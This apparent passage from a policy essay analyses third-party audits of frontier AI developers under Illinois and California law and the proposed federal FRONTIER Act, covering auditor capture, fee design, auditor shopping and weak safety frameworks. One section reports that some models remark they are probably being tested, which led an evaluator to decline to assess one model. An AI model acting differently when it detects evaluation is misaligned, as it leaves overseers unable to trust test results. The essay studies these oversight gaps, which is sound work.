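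Rivals' compliance shows that a developer can stay in business under the law, but it does not show that the developer's trade secrets are worthless. A better reply to the trade-secret claim is that the law requires so little disclosure. A summary might name the source of a dataset and the period of collection, and the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. But a less detailed summary is also less useful to an artist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

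American courts are generally more willing to uphold laws that require companies to state plain facts about a product than laws that require them to express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment with a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other disputed content. A list of an AI developer's datasets is much closer to plain fact than those reports are.

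SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts, such as a model's release date and its score on a test, and judgments, such as whether a risk is catastrophic or a safeguard is adequate. California can argue that developers choose their own thresholds and wording, but the social media companies were also describing their own policies. A win for xAI would therefore make a challenge to SB 53 more likely. A win for California would protect SB 53's factual requirements more securely than the required judgments about risk.

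## Third-party auditors of frontier AI

Frontier developers now have to publish safety information, but officials have few ways to check it. An outside auditor could do a *compliance audit*, which checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires, or an *adequacy assessment*, which judges whether the developer's measures are good enough. A developer whose framework requires little can pass a compliance audit even if its models are dangerous.

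Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. California has created a voluntary status and a register for auditors, and a bill in Congress would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. These plans build on a small group of evaluators who currently work by agreement with developers.

### What outside evaluators can see now

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. Its access depends on the developer. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR had to take most of those answers on trust. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR noted that it had not needed such approval for any other report on its website.

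METR said at the time that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to their models. Developers can refuse access next time, so an unpaid evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Government testers can use classified information about weapons that a private auditor would not have. The two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but the public learns of many of their findings only from the developer's own system card. When it was founded, the British institute said its tests were not meant to declare any system safe.

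These arrangements resemble the model by Ali and colleagues, in which the owner sees the score before deciding whether to publish it.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 report from the nonprofit AVERI, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much an audit can establish. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that could catch a developer trying to deceive its auditors. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The labels would help readers distinguish a two-week test from a thorough investigation, even if both found nothing wrong. But because the levels grade only the strength of the evidence, a developer with poor safeguards could still get a high-assurance audit that accurately described those safeguards.

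### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees may tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

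Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had approved it. A company may have good reasons to control who sends confidential material to an evaluator. But if employees believe that speaking candidly to an auditor could get them fired, the auditor will hear mainly what managers have approved.

The new laws do little about this. Illinois protects safety employees who report a danger or a violation to state officials, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an outside auditor. California's auditor law protects the auditor's employees, not those of the company under audit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the federal bill, criticizes the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft.

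### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows California's SB 53 closely but adds an audit requirement. From January 2028, every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party each year to check its compliance.

The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The developer must follow its own framework, so the auditor also checks whether it does. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it. This gap is surprising because officials have no easy way to learn about an incident that a developer fails to report.

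An auditor needs no license, but it must show that it is competent and has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer a large consulting contract.

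The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to question staff or test a model.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and name the people who took part. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

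A developer that does not get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The same fines apply if it breaks its own framework, so an honest report may give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that reaches a wrong conclusion.

### California

California regulates auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons such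 as conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, according to a July analysis for the California Assembly. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with the law, and "advanced safety standards" would have identified systems that substantially exceeded it. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and both sets of standards, but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

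If the two sets of standards had been kept, a buyer could have distinguished a developer that only obeyed the law from one that did much more. An IVO must now report each year on its methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any developer.

If a model causes harm and someone sues, a court may take into account that an audit took place, though the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for audits, but also a reason to prefer an auditor that is likely to approve of them.

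The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work and must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Their reports must state what they did not examine and where they lacked access, which helps readers avoid mistaking a narrow audit for a broad one. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

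The rules on moving between auditors and developers weakened as the bill advanced. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they may do so the day after it ends.

Registration also reveals little about an auditor's skill. An applicant supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers who overlook the notice might still treat a registration number as a sign of quality, although it is little more informative than Lizzeri's certificate, which showed only who had paid.

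### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill with no legal force. Its annual compliance audit is nearly the same as the Illinois one, with two improvements. Auditors would have access to a developer's staff and systems as well as its documents. A federal official would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit by complying with an empty one.

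The larger change is an adequacy assessment for "very large" frontier developers. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire a federally licensed IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

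The IVO would assess the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend work on the model.

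The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). In September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month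 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | law, audits from 2028 | law, IVO criteria due by 2028 and register by 2029 | bill | bill |
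| Developer must take part | yes, if large | no | yes, if large | yes, if very large |
| Auditor needs | competence | registration for some audits; IVO status is optional | competence | a federal license |
| Frequency | yearly | not set | yearly | at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | developer | developer | developer | developer and government together |
| What the public gets | summary and redacted report | nothing required | summary and redacted report | summary and redacted report |

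If the bill passed, it might replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override.

### Fees that do not depend on the result

Illinois law, California's IVO law and the rules for the federal compliance audit all forbid developers to pay more for a good report. These bans remove the crudest form of capture, in which an auditor loses its fee if it finds a violation. The FRONTIER Act leaves payment rules for licensed IVOs to later regulations on conflicts of interest.

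A flat fee does not make an auditor's report informative. In Lizzeri's model, a monopoly certifier charged a flat fee and never lied, yet it earned the most by revealing almost nothing. Flat fees also leave auditors with an incentive to please clients in order to keep their business, as they do for rating agencies. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from each of five developers, a damaging report on one of them could cost it future fees worth $20 million today at an interest rate of 10%.

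The market for these audits will be small, because few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years. An accounting firm that loses a client can find another among thousands, but an IVO that upset two or three developers might have to close.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by requiring IVOs to hold a license. In the example, the five clients are worth $100 million in total. An IVO that reports honestly and loses one client keeps $80 million. If it reports leniently, it keeps all $100 million unless the government finds out and revokes its license. Leniency therefore pays only if the chance of being found out is below 20%.

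If a false assessment were discovered only after an actual disaster, the chance of discovery would be far lower than that. But the bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding. If a different team rechecked one assessment in four and always recognized a false one, it would be in an assessor's interest to report honestly. The bill doesn't require rechecks or say that a different team must do them, so much would depend on how the Under Secretary used this power.

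The threat to their licenses could also make IVOs too cautious. An IVO is safe if it has identified a problem and recommended a fix, so it has a reason to list every conceivable weakness. Officials could then struggle to find the important recommendations in a long report.

The bill gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over disasters involving the models they assess. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is less alarming than it sounds, because Xu and colleagues found that making certifiers more liable can reduce trust when certification is compulsory, and small auditors could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. But it means a careless IVO risks losing almost nothing except its license.

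### Choosing a lenient auditor

In all of these designs, the developer picks its own auditor, so if auditors honestly disagree, it can find a favorable one without bribing anyone. Suppose a developer promised "appropriate" outside testing and did very little. If each auditor independently has an even chance of calling this a material deviation, a developer that consults three auditors has a seven in eight chance of finding at least one that would not.

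The Illinois Act makes the developer publish the audit report it receives, so it cannot commission three reports and publish only the most favorable. It could still discuss a problem with several auditors before hiring one, or dismiss an auditor before the report is finished. American public companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the previous one. A similar rule for AI developers would cost little and make shopping for a favorable auditor more visible.

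The FRONTIER Act requires that an IVO's report go to the government and the developer simultaneously, which prevents the developer from suppressing a bad report, but the developer could still hire a different IVO next time. Licensed IVOs would also propose their own tests and methods, so developers might look for the one with the easiest plan. The Under Secretary would have to find each plan adequate before issuing a license, but some adequate plans could still be easier than others.

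The safeguards that worked together in the Gujarat pollution experiment are mostly missing.

| Safeguard | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that does not depend on the result | required | required for IVOs | required for compliance audits; left to later rules for IVOs |
| Payment from a central pool | no | no | no |
| Random assignment of auditors | no | no | no |
| Rechecks | no | no | possible, if the Under Secretary orders them |
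| Bonus for accuracy | no | no | no |

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in pollution. Hundreds of firms could measure chimney smoke, but few can investigate a frontier developer, and some of those may have worked for it. Still, an official could choose between two or three qualified auditors. A central pool of audit fees looks more practical, because Illinois already plans to charge large developers for administering its Act. The legislature could authorize the state to collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself.

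### Required contents and permitted cuts

Illinois law creates demand for audits, so an auditor does not need to offer coarse grades to attract customers. It also cannot simply issue a pass, because the law lists what every report must contain and so sets much of the disclosure rule in advance.

The most important required statement, whether the developer has "substantially complied", is nevertheless close to pass or fail, so it will not distinguish between developers if nearly all of them pass. Readers will learn more from the parts about deviations, methods and internal controls if auditors write them in detail. But an auditor that wants to keep its client can meet the requirements with uninformative paragraphs, and the Act gives no regulator the job of rejecting them.

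The developer then decides what to remove from the public copy, under the same redaction rules as California's SB 53. Readers therefore cannot rule out that the developer has cited security to hide an embarrassing result.

Illinois officials have the same difficulty. The Act gives the emergency management agency and the Attorney General only the redacted report, even if they request access. They might obtain the full version in an investigation, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. But they would first need a reason to suspect a problem, and that reason might be in the redacted passages.

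Readers can rely a little more on the developer's summary because the ban on misleading statements would make it illegal for the developer to present a report of serious deviations as a favorable one.

The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point, at least for adequacy assessments. The IVO would send its report directly to the government. A state or federal attorney general who thought the public version hid too much could ask for a review, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redactions were justified. The bill is less clear about compliance audits. One provision has the developer send officials a redacted report, while another requires it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

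### Compliance with a weak framework

Suppose one developer writes a framework that would remove 30% of the risk from its models, and follows it completely. Another writes one that would remove 90%, but follows only nine-tenths of it.

| | Risk removed if the framework is followed | Share carried out | Risk actually removed | Audit finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest framework | 30% | all | 30% | complied |
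| Ambitious framework | 90% | nine-tenths | 81% | material deviation |

The safer developer gets the worse report and may be fined. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year. An audit strengthens the incentive to promise less, because without one a broken promise might go undetected.

Supporters of compliance audits can reasonably reply that frameworks are public, so anyone can see when one is modest, but outsiders cannot see whether a developer follows its framework. In Grossman's terms, an unaudited promise about internal safety work is close to cheap talk, and a reliable audit turns it into verifiable information. A developer with a strong framework could then prove that it follows it, and by the unraveling argument, other developers would face pressure to match it.

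That pressure depends on somebody rewarding the stronger framework, which customers may not do when other people bear most of the risk. Minimum requirements for frameworks, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would hold developers with modest frameworks to a basic standard even if customers don't care.

### What counts as good enough

An adequacy assessment avoids the problem of weak promises, but someone has to define adequacy. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

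Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Another safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected damage, but the definition does not require it, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk. A developer with a very useful model could therefore leave out precautions that cost much less than the damage they would prevent. The Under Secretary might be able to correct this through the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

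The definition also requires numbers that nobody has. If the chance of disaster in the example were 6% instead of 1%, the expected damage would be $600 billion and the model would fail. Because such a disaster has never happened, two competent assessors could easily differ by that much. A developer would prefer the assessor with the lower estimate, and officials would struggle to prove that estimate wrong.

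This uncertainty is the best argument for auditing compliance first. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and another auditor can repeat the check. But the easiest things to verify may have little to do with the danger.

### What the tests can miss

An auditor that tests a model sees only a sample of its behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers together give the model a million tasks a day, they would encounter the problem about 100 times a day.

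A favorable test result should still reassure people somewhat. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, that chance is about 6%.

Tests can miss more problems when a capable model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably in a test. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo had seen so many such remarks that it did not think it could learn much about the model without substantial further experiments. A developer that wanted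 a clean report might have preferred an evaluator willing to give an assessment anyway.

Timing is another weakness of an annual audit. A developer may release several models between reports, and may use a new model internally before anyone outside has examined it. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day updates better match the speed of development, but an IVO can send one only if it is watching closely enough to notice a change.

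The Illinois audit partly avoids the limits of testing because it does not require the auditor to test models. An auditor could find that a developer followed every step of its framework and still have no view on whether the developer's models were safe. That finding would be legitimate, but journalists and customers may well read it as a statement about safety.

### The case for starting anyway

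The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents California's voluntary framework as a way to establish independent assessments with credible methods. Starting with a voluntary framework lets the state learn which methods work before requiring them, and lets new auditors gain experience. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing developers will help write the criteria. In Illinois, by contrast, developers that cannot find competent auditors in 2028 could face fines. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by starting the duty a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for clients.

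A voluntary system still depends on somebody penalizing the developers that don't take part. Insurers, large customers or courts might do so in California, but the law does not require them to.

Audits can also help developers find their own mistakes, even when the public learns little. A developer asked for evidence that a safeguard works may discover that it does not, much as American water systems may have learned from compiling their own reports. A detailed private report serves this purpose better than a public grade, and a developer that wants to find its mistakes has reason to choose a strict auditor.

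Supporters add that financial auditing also began with loose standards and improved over time. But audits do not improve automatically. Gujarat's pollution audits were still unreliable after 13 years, and became accurate only at the plants where researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.
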